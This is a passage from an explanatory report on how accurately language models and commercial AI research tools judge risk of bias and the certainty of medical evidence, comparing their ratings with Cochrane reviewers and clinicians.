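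A model will agree more often with people who read the same documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three new reviewers read only the article. Averaged across domains, the model agreed with the new reviewers 74.2% of the time and with Cochrane's reviewers 65.2% of the time. The gap was widest for selective reporting, where agreement was 93.8% with the new reviewers and 73.8% with Cochrane's. The otto-SR abstract does not specify which documents the model or the adjudicators used for the risk-of-bias phase.

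**The statistic.** Suppose two raters both choose "low" for 90 of 100 trials and disagree on the other 10. In five of those, only the first rater chooses "high", and in the other five, only the second does. Raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater has chosen "low" 95 times, so kappa puts agreement by chance at 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05

Gwet's AC1, the version for categories without an order, has the same form but estimates chance differently. With two categories, it uses 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "low" ratings. Here that is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095:

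AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.89

AC2 extends AC1 to ordered ratings and gives partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring ones. Its defenders say that kappa is misleadingly low when most trials fall into one category, and that raters who agree 90% of the time should not score below zero. But these two raters never agreed that any trial was high-risk, which is more informative than an AC1 of 0.89 for someone who wants a model to catch flawed trials.

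Gandhi and colleagues calculated both kappa and AC2 for the same ratings. For single domains, where most ratings were low, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.63 and AC2 from 0.56 to 0.87. The difference was smaller for overall ratings, which were more evenly spread. For these, agreement between o3 and the panel was 0.23 by kappa and 0.33 by AC2.

The choice of statistic therefore explains only part of otto-SR's result. AC2 can't be higher than the agreement it is calculated from, so a value of 0.98 requires at least 98% agreement after partial credit. No other team in the table came close to that. The adjudicated reference probably accounts for much of the difference, and otto-SR may also be better at the task. Publishing the counts of "low", "some concerns" and "high" ratings for both sides would help settle this, as would a comparison with the ratings before adjudication.

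### Which domains depend on outside knowledge

Models do best when a sentence in the article answers the question. The clearest case is how researchers generated the random sequence, which had a kappa of 0.60 in the test of GEPA. In the 75-trial test, ChatGPT-4o reached 0.54 for randomisation, compared with 0.215 overall. RoB 2 combines sequence generation with concealment, which authors often don't report, and this may be why randomisation was the weakest domain for o3-mini-high, at 62.1% accuracy. Models also make plain mistakes, as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a sentence describing a random list made in Excel but still answered "no information".

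o3-mini-high scored highest on the outcome measurement domain, at 87.9%, but always answering "low" would have scored 86.2%. The harder cases are outcomes that patients report themselves. When patients know their treatment but the staff collecting their answers do not, some Cochrane reviewers count the assessment as blinded. Huang and colleagues do not, because they treat the patient as the assessor. A model can follow either rule, but it has to be told which one to use.

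A program should be well suited to assessing bias from missing data, because the first step is to compare the number of patients randomised with the number who have results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked the wrong numbers, which led to errors in its later answers. Judging why patients dropped out is harder. If they left because the treatment made them worse, the remaining results will look too good, and the article may not say why they left.

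To judge selective reporting, an assessor needs the plan that the researchers wrote before they saw the data, because a report that omits an unwelcome analysis can otherwise look complete. Claude 2 had a kappa of only 0.10 in this domain, partly because it overlooked available protocols or didn't detect that a trial had none.

Judging deviations from the intended treatment requires the most clinical knowledge. Slides from a Cochrane (2025) methods meeting describe a trial that compared an invasive heart procedure with conservative management. During follow-up, 40% of the conservative group had the procedure anyway. This need not bias the estimated effect of assignment, because doctors may also turn to the procedure in ordinary practice when symptoms get worse, so an assessor has to know what doctors would have done outside the trial. Agreement between o3 and the panel in this domain was close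 to chance (kappa 0.03).

In the test of o3-mini-high, 55 of the 74 disagreements between the model and the reviewers were about how to judge the facts, and only 19 came from finding different facts. Better reading alone would therefore leave most of the disagreements unresolved.

### How much agreement to expect

Human reviewers often disagree too. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues cite a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which four people applied RoB 2 to 70 trials and reached a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall rating. Dhrangadhariya (2026) reported kappas between human annotators ranging from −0.235 to 1.0 in a study of 41 trials. In the July 2026 study, the original reviewers gave the same overall rating as the panel for 54% of the trials. o3 matched the panel for 46%, but raised far more false alarms than the original reviewers.

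A model could agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with one another. Suppose every trial has a correct rating, and two teams each find it 80% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the two wrong ratings. The teams would agree with each other on about 66% of the trials, while a perfect model would agree with each team on 80%. But a model couldn't approach 100% agreement with ratings that contain so many errors.

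However, many disagreements arise from reviewers applying different standards rather than from errors. Minozzi and colleagues later had four people write detailed instructions for one topic before rating its trials. Their agreement (kappa) rose from −0.15 in a practice round to 0.42. A developer could publish similar instructions for a model, covering points such as who counts as the assessor of a patient-reported outcome.

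Until models do better, they may be more useful as a second rater. Rose and colleagues calculate that if ChatGPT replaced one of two reviewers and a person settled every disagreement, 100 trials would take about 149 human assessments, compared with 219 for two people who agreed 81% of the time. This estimate of workload doesn't account for flaws that the reviewer and the model both miss.

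## How well models rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence

After reviewers have found the trials, copied the numbers and judged each study's risk of bias, they still have to rate the certainty of the combined evidence for each outcome. Researchers have tested programs on this step, giving some of them data that people had already prepared, some the studies themselves, and some only a one-sentence claim. The results range from near-perfect agreement with human raters to no better than guessing, and much of the variation reflects what the programs were given.

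### Applying rules to prepared data

A program that applies fixed rules doesn't need a language model. Someone enters the pooled estimate, its interval, each trial's weight and risk-of-bias rating, and answers to a few questions, and the program calculates the deductions. The rules below are made up for illustration, but they use quantities GRADE raters commonly look at.

| Domain | Illustrative rule | Result for IRIS | Cochrane team |
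|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Deduct one level if trials at high risk carry more than half the weight | None: the Botswana trial carries 30% | One level |
| Imprecision | Deduct one level if the interval includes both no effect and an important effect, and two if it includes both important benefit and important harm | Two levels: the interval runs from half the risk to 25 times the risk | Two levels |
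| Inconsistency | Deduct one level if I² is above 50% | One level: I² is 54% | None |
| Indirectness | Deduct one level if the reviewer records a gap between the evidence and the question | One level, if the reviewer records the subjective diagnosis | One level |
| Publication bias | With ten or more trials, deduct one level if small trials show suspiciously large effects | None: there are only two trials | None |

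Both columns add up to four levels of deductions, so the program and the Cochrane team would both rate the evidence very low. But they disagree on two of the five domains. A study that compared only the final grades would count this as a success, even though the program did not account for the unblinded assessors in Botswana. Agreement is also easier at the bottom of the scale, because any three deductions are enough for a very low rating.

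The rule for imprecision can be stricter. GRADE raters often ask whether a review has at least as many patients as one properly planned trial would need, a number called the optimal information size. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of patients per group is about:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks in the two groups. Late starters had a risk of 8.7%. A trial would need about 2,900 patients per group to detect a relative increase of a quarter, to 10.9%, but only about 230 per group to detect a doubling. The two IRIS trials had 205 patients in total, too few to detect either increase, but in a larger review the choice between them could decide the grade. A program can do this calculation instantly once somebody has chosen the size of effect that matters.

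Indirectness is the hardest domain to reduce to a rule because someone has to compare the patients, treatments and outcomes in the trials with those in the question. A program without a language model can only pass on what that person enters.

Kamso and colleagues (2026) reported 96% to 100% agreement for automated ratings of 374 comparisons. However, 292 of the comparisons (78%) rested on a single study. A single study can't be inconsistent with others or be tested statistically for publication bias, so two of the five domains need hardly any judgement for these comparisons. The other 82 comparisons, which had more than one study, matter most for mixed evidence. Agreement of 96% would leave about 15 disagreements, and if all of them fell among these 82, agreement on them would be only about 82%.

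URSE, another automated tool, did much worse, with 63.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.44. Based on those figures, chance alone would have produced about 34% agreement, so URSE did much better than guessing but still gave a different rating more than a third of the time. GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's own tool, was still under evaluation in 2026.

### Reaching a conclusion from the studies

A chatbot has no prepared table, so it has to make the judgements that people made for these tools. Polzak and colleagues tested something close to this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews published between 2014 and 2024. Three annotators rewrote individual findings from the reviews as questions about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. For each question, the model received the studies behind the finding. There were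 329 articles in all, and the model got the full text of the 114 for which it was freely available and the abstracts of the rest.

The annotators kept a question only if the answer could be worked out from this material. Studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis had to provide usable numbers. The model chose one of five conclusions, including "uncertain effect" for cases where the reviewers analysed the data without reaching a definite conclusion. It didn't have to search for anything or give a GRADE rating.

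MedEvidence tests certainty only indirectly. If the reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, which is typical wording for low-certainty evidence, the annotators recorded the answer as "lower", just as they would for a high-certainty finding. A model that answered "lower" in both cases would be marked correct without having to distinguish weak evidence from strong.

In the first version of the study, from May 2025, Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% of answers correct (95% interval 56.4 to 68.5), and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Neither models designed to reason at length nor models with extra medical training did consistently better than others. Accuracy rose with the certainty the Cochrane reviewers had assigned to the evidence.

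For each of the five conclusions, the researchers also calculated recall, the share of questions with that correct answer that the models got right. Recall was highest for "higher" and "lower" and lowest for "uncertain effect", which even the better models often confused with "no difference". This is a serious error, because "no difference" is a finding about a treatment, while "uncertain effect" means the reviewers could not reach a finding. A wide interval that includes the value for no effect is compatible with both benefit and harm.

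One question that every model got wrong was whether daily testing led to more infections than ten days of isolation among pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case at school. The Cochrane reviewers were uncertain, because the interval was wide and test data for staff were available from only 76% of the schools that used isolation and 83% of those that used daily testing. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but mentioned neither problem. It answered "no difference", citing a ratio of 0.96 (interval 0.75 to 1.22) for infections with symptoms, when the question was about all infections.

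Other mistakes had little to do with certainty. The reviewers had found with high certainty that the cholera vaccine Dukoral protects people, but DeepSeek V3 answered that the risk of cholera was "higher", because it compared two doses with three instead of comparing the vaccine with a placebo. In a question about draining fluid after surgery, two trials had results in different directions. The model answered "uncertain effect", whereas the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant difference. A model could avoid this second mistake by running the meta-analysis in ordinary software. On at least one question, DeepSeek V3 reached the right conclusion but was marked wrong because it put the answer in bold type, so 62.4% slightly understates its accuracy.

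### Why accuracy fell when studies disagreed

DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped from 92% to 41% when no single study supported the review's answer. Polzak and colleagues conclude from this that models struggle to judge the quality of evidence and to stay sceptical of it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the support for it is weaker than the two figures suggest. To decide whether a study supported the review, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3 that study alone and checked whether its answer matched the reviewers'. A study could therefore count as disagreeing because DeepSeek V3 had misread it. When a question has only one study, this check is almost identical to the test itself, so DeepSeek V3 would be expected to fail the test if it failed the check. Two clinicians who judged 50 studies each in the same way agreed with DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time. The other models didn't produce the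 labels but showed the same trend, which is better evidence that the trend is real.

Telling models to weigh the evidence did not solve the problem. In a second set of instructions, the researchers asked them to describe each study's design and population and to grade it on a scale from 1a, for systematic reviews of randomised trials, to 5, for expert opinion. This helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's performance dropped by nearly 20%. The scale is a poor substitute for GRADE because it ranks studies mainly by design, and the trials in a Cochrane review often have the same design. The experiment shows that a generic hierarchy of evidence doesn't help much, but it didn't test whether detailed GRADE rules would.

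The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds several checks. In a check for leakage, DeepSeek V3 answered only 32.4% of the questions correctly without the studies, so it had not simply memorised the reviews. In another, giving the models three worked examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2%, slightly above DeepSeek V3's best, but lowered DeepSeek V3's to 57.5%. The new version also includes GPT-oss-120B, which OpenAI released openly in August 2025. It scored below DeepSeek V3 whether the sources were abstracts, full texts or a mixture.

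The ICLR version also has a human baseline. Three clinicians unconnected to the project each answered the same 20 questions, using the same material as the models and taking about ten minutes per question. They scored between 65% and 75%, averaging 71.7%, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.43. Every question was answered correctly by at least one clinician.

This suggests that clinicians in a hurry do somewhat better than the best model, but 20 questions are too few to be sure. A score of 15 out of 20 has a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 89%, which includes DeepSeek V3's 62.4%. Distinguishing 62% accuracy from 72% would take about 340 questions each for the clinicians and the model if they answered separate sets. The clinicians also scored below 100%, so much of the models' shortfall may come from the task itself. A Cochrane team spends months on a review and reads every article in full, while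 the clinicians and models often had only abstracts.

### Ratings of single papers in cancer and genetics

Later models did better at assessing research on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in women. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with seven specialists on 24 papers about this question. Three specialists assessed each paper, and the models did so in November 2025. The specialists and models filled in the same long questionnaire, whose section on evidence ended with a score from 1 to 5 for the strength of the paper's evidence.

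Most of the models' strength scores matched the expert consensus or were one level away. GPT-5 tended to be slightly stricter than the experts and the Gemini models slightly more lenient. The researchers report no significant differences between the groups on this score, but their p-value for the overall comparison is 0.0197, below their threshold of 0.05. Perhaps no single model differed significantly after they corrected for multiple comparisons, but the result is less clear than they suggest.

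The method also makes it fairly easy for a model to pass. The researchers averaged the differences between all pairs of raters, first for the three experts and then with a model added as a fourth rater. Suppose the experts all give a paper 3 and the model gives it 4. The experts' average difference is 0. Adding the model raises the average to only 0.5, even though it differs from every expert by one level, because three of the six pairs are experts who agree with each other. And with 24 papers, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the ratings are equivalent.

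The models diverged more when they applied ten criteria for causation, including whether infection comes before the cancer and whether more exposure goes with more disease. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates in public data. Such a comparison can't show that any patient was infected, yet the Gemini models gave the paper 8 and 10 out of 10. The experts mostly gave papers between 0 and 4, and GPT-5's scores were close to theirs.

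All four models were poor at spotting contradictions within a full paper. A human evaluator had found 13, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of them, one each. When the researchers supplied just the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11, so a system that checks a paper section by section might catch many more. In a separate test, GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two papers 30 times, and its answers were about 92% stable, so a reader who asked for a rating twice would sometimes get different ratings.

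In *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining*, Saadat and Fellay (2026) found that models were much worse at rating the strength of evidence. They worked with ClinGen, a project in which experts judge whether particular genetic variants cause disease. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on what a variant does. The experts record whether an experiment suggests damage or normal function, and whether that evidence is supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, read a full paper and then made both judgments about a given variant.

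o4-mini got the direction of the evidence right 96% of the time on papers where it could find the right variant and reach a decision. The published rates imply that about nine in ten of these cases pointed to damage, so always answering "damage" would have scored about 90%. But o4-mini also recognised 83% of the cases of normal function, compared with 37% for GPT-4o mini, so it was not just repeating the most common answer. Both models chose the correct strength of the evidence from four options only about 34% to 36% of the time.

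Saadat and Fellay suggest that strength was harder to judge because it depends on how well researchers validated the laboratory test, and those details are often scattered across figures, tables and supplements. The reference answers may also have contributed to the difficulty, since another model, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted them from the curators' comments.

Different scoring explains part of the contrast with the cancer papers. Saadat and Fellay required an exact match, whereas the other study counted ratings one level apart as good agreement. Random picks from four equally common levels would match exactly 25% of the time and fall within one level 62.5% of the time. GPT-5 is also much stronger than GPT-4o mini. Neither study asked a model to combine papers. A model could rate each of the 24 breast cancer papers exactly as an expert would and still misjudge how far the whole set supports a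 causal link, because that depends on how the papers' results fit together.

### Stating a grade from the claim alone

Grading is hardest when a model is given only the claim, as when a chatbot answers from memory. Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open-weight models this way in June 2026, and the grades they stated were no better than chance. Only his probe, a type of classifier, recovered a signal from the models' activations.

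When a model processes a claim, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for the last word or word fragment. Call this list h. The probe learns one set of weights, w, and a constant, b, for each grade. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(grade k) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Training the probe doesn't change the model. Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on 14,425 graded claims, used another 3,093 to choose the most informative layer, and tested the probe on a further 3,093.

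He measured the result mainly by AUROC, averaged over the four grades. For each grade, AUROC is the percentage of the time that the probe gives a claim with that grade a higher probability of having it than a claim without it. Guessing scores 50. The median across the 22 models was 71.8, with a range of 69.5 to 75.7. When he shuffled the grades before training, so that there was nothing to learn, the median fell to 44.8.

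Tayebi Arasteh's own checks give reason to doubt that the models can judge how strong the evidence is but fail to report it. A classifier that used no language model and only counted words and short sequences of letters scored 78.9. Adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest score, and larger models in the same family generally did worse. If the signal in the activations came from an understanding of medical research, it would probably be stronger in more capable models.

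The probe also did not generalise across grading schemes. The claims came from three schemes: the US Preventive Services Task Force (which issues letter grades for preventive care), a similar body for community programmes, and an automated database of trials. A probe trained on two schemes and tested on the third scored 52.0, which is about chance. Within a single scheme, where all the claims have a similar style, the median was 59.9. Much of the original 71.8 therefore came from recognising a claim's source and phrasing.

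Some of the reference grades are doubtful too. To compare the schemes, Tayebi Arasteh converted them to one scale from high to very low, and put the task force's grades D and I together in the bottom category. But D means the task force is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does harm, whereas I means the evidence is insufficient. The conversion therefore treats good evidence against a service as a lack of evidence. Only 122 claims came from the task force, so this hardly affects the overall accuracy, but it makes the failure to transfer between schemes harder to interpret.

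The "high" grade has a similar problem. About three-quarters of the 513 claims with that grade described medical practices that a later trial had overturned, but they kept the grade they seemed to deserve before the trial. A model that knew about the trial and answered "low" would be marked wrong. These claims made up less than 3% of the test set, so they can't explain why the stated grades were so poor.

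Tayebi Arasteh also tried to use the signal by pushing the models' activations in the direction associated with higher grades as they generated text, but this changed their stated certainty no more than a push in a random direction. A version of the probe that only separated weak evidence from stronger evidence had a median AUROC of 69.2. He proposes it as a lightweight way to flag claims for a person to check, though an ordinary text classifier would do about as well. Neither would be safe to use on a new subject without more testing, given how badly the probe transferred.

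The study tested no model above 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how the best systems would perform. Different instructions or extra training might also have improved the answers. But a model without access to the underlying studies can at best reproduce a grade that someone else assigned, or infer one from how people usually write about the subject.

### A test with search and current models

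On present evidence, a program's ratings become less trustworthy as it does more of the grading itself. Fixed rules can reproduce human grades when people have already made most of the judgements. Models that read the studies often reach the reviewers' conclusion, but they do worst where the reviewers were uncertain, which is where a reader most needs a warning. In the models tested, grades given from memory had almost no value. This is a reason for developers to build systems that retrieve the studies, extract the data and use published rules to calculate the final grade, rather than just ask a model how strong the evidence is.

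None of these studies tested a current frontier model with web search, which many people now use. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and the models that did best at rating strength rated only single papers. Cochrane's trial of AI tools will examine how errors in screening and extraction affect certainty ratings, but the tools won't assign the ratings themselves.

A suitable test would take questions from Cochrane reviews published after the model's training ended. The model would search for the studies itself, with the review blocked so that it couldn't copy the answer. For each outcome, it would report a pooled estimate, the deduction in each GRADE domain and the final grade. Two human teams would rate the same outcomes independently, so that researchers could compare the model's disagreements with the teams to the teams' disagreements with each other.

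The researchers would need to report overrating and underrating separately. A model that rates moderate evidence as low makes readers too cautious, while one that rates very low evidence as high could lead a patient to start or refuse a treatment for no good reason. The researchers should also run the test again with data that people have checked. If the grades improved greatly, the main problem would be finding and reading the studies. If they hardly changed, the model would be misapplying GRADE, and fixed rules might correct that.

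## How AI research tools show the strength of evidence

Several companies sell AI tools that search research papers and summarise their findings. Consensus sorts papers by how they answer the user's question and displays the totals. Elicit takes users through a systematic review and fills in tables. Scite labels citations as supporting or contrasting. OpenEvidence and the deep-research modes of general chatbots write their answers as prose. A count of papers is the simplest of these displays, but it can give the wrong answer even when every paper is sound.

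### Why counting studies misleads

When someone's heart stops, an untrained bystander can press on the chest continuously or pause now and then to give rescue breaths. A Cochrane review pooled three trials that compared the two methods. No single trial found a significant difference in how many patients survived to leave hospital, but the pooled result favoured continuous compressions, with a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). If 100 of every 1,000 patients survived with pauses, about 121 would survive without them.

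Polzak and colleagues include this question in MedEvidence, where the correct answer is "higher". A model answered "no difference" because survival was similar in all three trials, in effect only counting three "not significant" results.

The arithmetic shows how three inconclusive trials can add up to a result. The pooled interval implies a standard error, on the logarithmic scale, of:

(ln 1.46 − ln 1.01) / 3.92 ≈ 0.094

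If the three trials were equally large and each found a ratio of exactly 1.21, each trial's standard error would be √3 times the pooled one, or about 0.163, and its interval would run from about 0.9 to 1.7. All three trials would count as "no significant difference" even though they found the same ratio.

Counting significant results would be more misleading with more trials. If the true ratio is 1.21, a trial of this size has about a 22% chance of finding a significant benefit, and the chance that at least two of three trials find one is about 12%. With 15 such trials, the chance that most of them find a significant benefit falls below 1%, even though the pooled interval would narrow to about 1.11 to 1.31 and leave little doubt about the benefit.

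Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, calls this method vote counting and notes that specialists in systematic reviews largely abandoned it decades ago. Tay is a librarian at Singapore Management University, which gives its staff and students access to the tool. He points out that vote counting can also exaggerate the case for a treatment. A study of 50 people counts as much as a study of 5,000, so a few small positive trials can outvote a large negative one. A study also counts as "yes" whether it finds a difference of 0.1 standard deviations or 0.8.

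Publication bias distorts the count further. Suppose researchers run 40 trials of a treatment, and 10 find that it works. If journals publish all 10 of those but only 10 of the other 30, half of the published trials will be positive, when the true share is a quarter. A meta-analysis has the same problem, but GRADE lets reviewers rate the evidence down for it.

### Consensus

Consensus displays a bar called the Consensus Meter when a user asks a yes-or-no question and the search finds enough relevant papers. The bar shows the share of papers that the software classes as "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". Clarkson University's guide *Consensus Tips* (July 2026) lists the same four categories that Tay described in late 2025. The bar doesn't weight papers by size or quality, and it doesn't estimate how large an effect is.

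*Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025) uses the example of whether teaching children chess improves their performance at school. Consensus classed seven papers as "yes" (the largest group, at 41%), two as "possibly", four as "mixed" and four as "no". But none of the seven "yes" papers was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis, which Consensus calls "tier one" studies. The tier-one studies were among the more negative papers, and Tay concludes that the evidence as a whole points to no causal effect.

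Tay based this conclusion on information that Consensus itself provided. For each answer, users can see the number of tier-one studies, the average age of the papers, their citations and the rank of their journals. Users who open these details may learn more than those who see only the bar, but they have to weigh the evidence themselves.

The tier-one label roughly matches the starting point of a GRADE rating, before reviewers consider reasons to lower it. Both IRIS trials would get the label, which would not show that the assessors in Botswana were unblinded. A language model also classifies the study designs, so some labels will be wrong.

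Other labels describe the journal or the paper's popularity. Consensus marks a journal as "rigorous" if it ranks in the top half on SciScore, and as "very rigorous" if it ranks in the top tenth. SciScore checks whether papers report details such as randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations. Tay objects that good journals publish weak studies too, and that SciScore's criteria suit biomedical research better than economics or sociology. Consensus also tags some papers as "highly cited". According to the University of Virginia Library, the tag comes with a note that citations don't necessarily make a paper's results more valid.

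Counting papers also counts the same data twice when a search finds both a review and the studies in it. If Consensus found the three CPR trials and the Cochrane review that pooled them, and classed each by its main conclusion, the bar would show 75% "no" and 25% "yes" on whether continuous compressions improve survival. But the review classed as "yes" already includes the data from all three trials, so it should replace them in the count.

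The count also depends on which papers Consensus selects. Its Quick mode summarises up to 10 papers, Pro up to 20 and Deep up to 50. The software ranks papers by relevance and by signs of research strength, including citations, recency and journal reputation. In one Deep search that Tay examined, it found 1,047 records, removed 333 that were duplicates or had no abstract, dropped another 141 as irrelevant, and chose 50 of the remaining 573. Users can see the search queries but not why the software chose those 50.

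For most papers behind a paywall, Consensus has only the abstract, which may leave out such details.

The McGill Office for Science and Society's *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?* gives examples of bars that conflicted with the text beside them. Asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, Consensus wrote that there was not enough evidence in humans, but its bar leaned heavily towards "yes". This can happen when a tool counts studies of mice together with studies of patients. The bars were similarly skewed for craniosacral therapy for chronic pain, essential oils for memory, and the absorption of fentanyl through the skin.

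Tay still finds the Meter useful for starting to explore a literature or for teaching undergraduates about its limits. He adds that Consensus does not recommend using it as a small meta-analysis.

### Elicit

Elicit's output is closer to the working papers of a systematic review. According to Elicit's current guide, the software initially searches for up to 1,000 papers and suggests screening criteria, which the user can edit. It excludes any paper that fails a criterion and shows the quotation supporting each decision. It then extracts data into a table with one column for each item, and clicking a cell shows the supporting passage.

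The guide's six steps, from setting up the review to generating a report, don't include pooling the results, assessing risk of bias or rating the certainty of the evidence. A user could add a column for whether the outcome assessors were blinded. For the IRIS trials, this might reveal the weakness in the Botswana study, but the user would still have to decide how much that weakness mattered.

A table like this would help with the CPR question if it listed the number of survivors and the total in each group. A reader could then enter those numbers into ordinary statistical software to calculate the pooled ratio. A reader who only compared the three conclusions in the table would make the same mistake as the model.

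Elicit's final report draws by default on the 80 papers with the highest screening scores, though subscribers to the more expensive plans can raise the limit to 200. The scores reflect how well a paper fits the user's question and criteria, so if more than 80 papers pass the screening, the report could leave out a large trial and include a smaller one. The omitted trial might be the study that would carry most of the weight in a meta-analysis.

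Elicit's reports cite a source sentence for each claim. According to Elicit's *Systematic Literature Reviews*, every report also has a methods section with the search strategies, tables summarising the papers, and a flow diagram based on PRISMA, a widely used standard for reporting systematic reviews. The diagram records how many papers the reviewers kept at each step. A reader can use this information to check how Elicit arrived at its set of papers, but it does not show how far to rely on the findings.

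### Scite, OpenEvidence and deep research

Scite counts citations to a study and labels them as supporting or contrasting. These counts can mislead much as a count of papers can. Suppose the second and third CPR teams each cited the first trial and reported that they also found no significant difference. The first trial would then have two supporting citations for "no difference", although the pooled data favour continuous compressions. The labels also describe how one paper was received, while a GRADE rating covers all the evidence on an outcome.

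OpenEvidence, which is aimed at health professionals, and the deep-research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini give written answers with sources. Because these answers are prose, any judgement about the strength of evidence depends on how each one is worded. The deep-research modes search repeatedly for ten minutes or more before writing a long report. Tay says they are slower than Consensus partly because they open web pages much as a person would, whereas Consensus looks papers up in an index.

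A deep-research mode could rely on a Cochrane review and report that review's rating of the evidence. If a user asked the mode for its own rating, it would have to carry out a systematic review first.

Elicit argues that general chatbots are unusable for systematic reviews because they don't follow a standard process with a reproducible search and documented exclusions. Elicit competes with those chatbots, but the concern is reasonable and also applies to specialised tools. When Tay repeated a Deep search on Consensus minutes apart, the rankings differed slightly, though the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly.

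### What the makers claim

In May 2026, Elicit published accuracy figures for its systematic-review workflow, after an evaluation that Elicit describes as covering 994 Cochrane reviews.

| Task | Elicit's own figure |
|---|---|
| Search | One search found 95% of the studies that 888 Cochrane reviews included |
| Screening abstracts | Sensitivity 97%, specificity 93% |
| Screening full texts | Sensitivity 99.5%, specificity 70% |
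| Extracting data | 96% accuracy for methods, participants and interventions |

The extraction figure excludes outcomes, which a meta-analysis depends on and which models extracted less accurately in earlier tests. The announcement also has no figure for how often a report's conclusions match the original reviews. Elicit does cite a preprint of a randomised trial in which its software invented 1.0% of 5,100 data points, about the same rate as experienced human reviewers.

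*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026), an abstract for a health-economics conference in November, gives nearly identical figures for full-text screening and extraction, so it probably reports the same evaluation. It adds that 81.2% of the papers that passed full-text screening were eligible. The rest, nearly one in five, could end up in the extraction table and the report unless a person removed them.

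Consensus makes the narrower claim that every paper it cites is real. Tay notes that the company accepts its software can still misread a real paper. Tests by Tay and by the McGill Office for Science and Society found no invented references. Citing only real papers is a useful safeguard, but it does not prevent misleading results such as the bar on ivermectin, which could be based entirely on genuine papers.

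### What outside tests have found

*Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* tested data extraction from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. Elicit extracted 81.4% of 602 data points accurately, compared with 86.7% for human reviewers. The company's own accuracy figure is 96%, but it comes from different reviews and from models released after this study appeared in December 2025. The researchers recommend using Elicit as a second reviewer alongside a person.

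In September 2025, a writer at McGill put four questions to Consensus, Elicit, OpenEvidence, SciSpace, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4. He judged the answers against his own knowledge of the evidence, without a scoring scheme or a matched systematic review. Overall accuracy was good, and every tool correctly answered that the antipsychotic Seroquel is not a treatment for an eye disease.

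The tools differed more on whether acetaminophen (paracetamol) is safe during pregnancy. Some studies have linked the drug to developmental disorders in children, but the illnesses the mothers took it for may explain the link. Consensus, Elicit, Gemini and ChatGPT mentioned this possible explanation, but OpenEvidence, SciSpace, Copilot and Claude did not. On homeopathy for respiratory infections, ChatGPT presented homeopaths and scientists as two sides to choose between, and Copilot listed supposed benefits.

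Repeating a question could change the answer. The writer asked Consensus about acetaminophen three times in Quick mode, and only one answer mentioned that the mother's illness might be the cause. On low birth weight, two answers said "some studies" had found no increased risk, while the third said large studies and systematic reviews had found this. Those phrases describe very different bodies of evidence. If the other tools vary as much, one answer from each is weak evidence of which tool is better.

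The wording of the question also affected the answer. When the writer asked about the "benefits" of cupping, a traditional therapy that applies suction to the skin, Consensus gave a favourable answer. When he asked for the "scientific consensus" on cupping, Consensus cited different papers and reported a lack of high-quality evidence.

Amy Bergeron, a medical librarian at the Université de Montréal, got contradictory answers from Consensus when she asked about reconstructing the mouth after cancer surgery. One type of tissue flap had more complications than another according to the Quick mode, but fewer according to the Pro mode. When the McGill writer repeated the question, the answer was "fewer" in both modes.

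After these tests, Consensus introduced Scholar Agent, a system for its Pro and Deep modes that was in place by November 2025. OpenAI describes it as built on GPT-5. The McGill writer had mostly used Quick mode, the free option, which Tay does not list among the modes that use Scholar Agent.

Polzak and colleagues systematically compared language models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, but they gave the models the right studies. They mention Elicit, OpenEvidence and deep research as tools already in use but did not test them. A product could do better than the models they tested by finding the published review, or worse by missing an important trial.

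Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a product each question with the published review available and again with it blocked, repeating each run several times because the answers vary.

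## What readers take from graded wording

An AI tool can find the right review and copy its grade correctly but still mislead a reader. Someone who has never heard of GRADE has to guess what "low certainty" means, and may not know that "likely" in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) stands for a range of probabilities. Both GRADE and the IPCC have tried to solve this with standard wording.

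### GRADE's standard sentences

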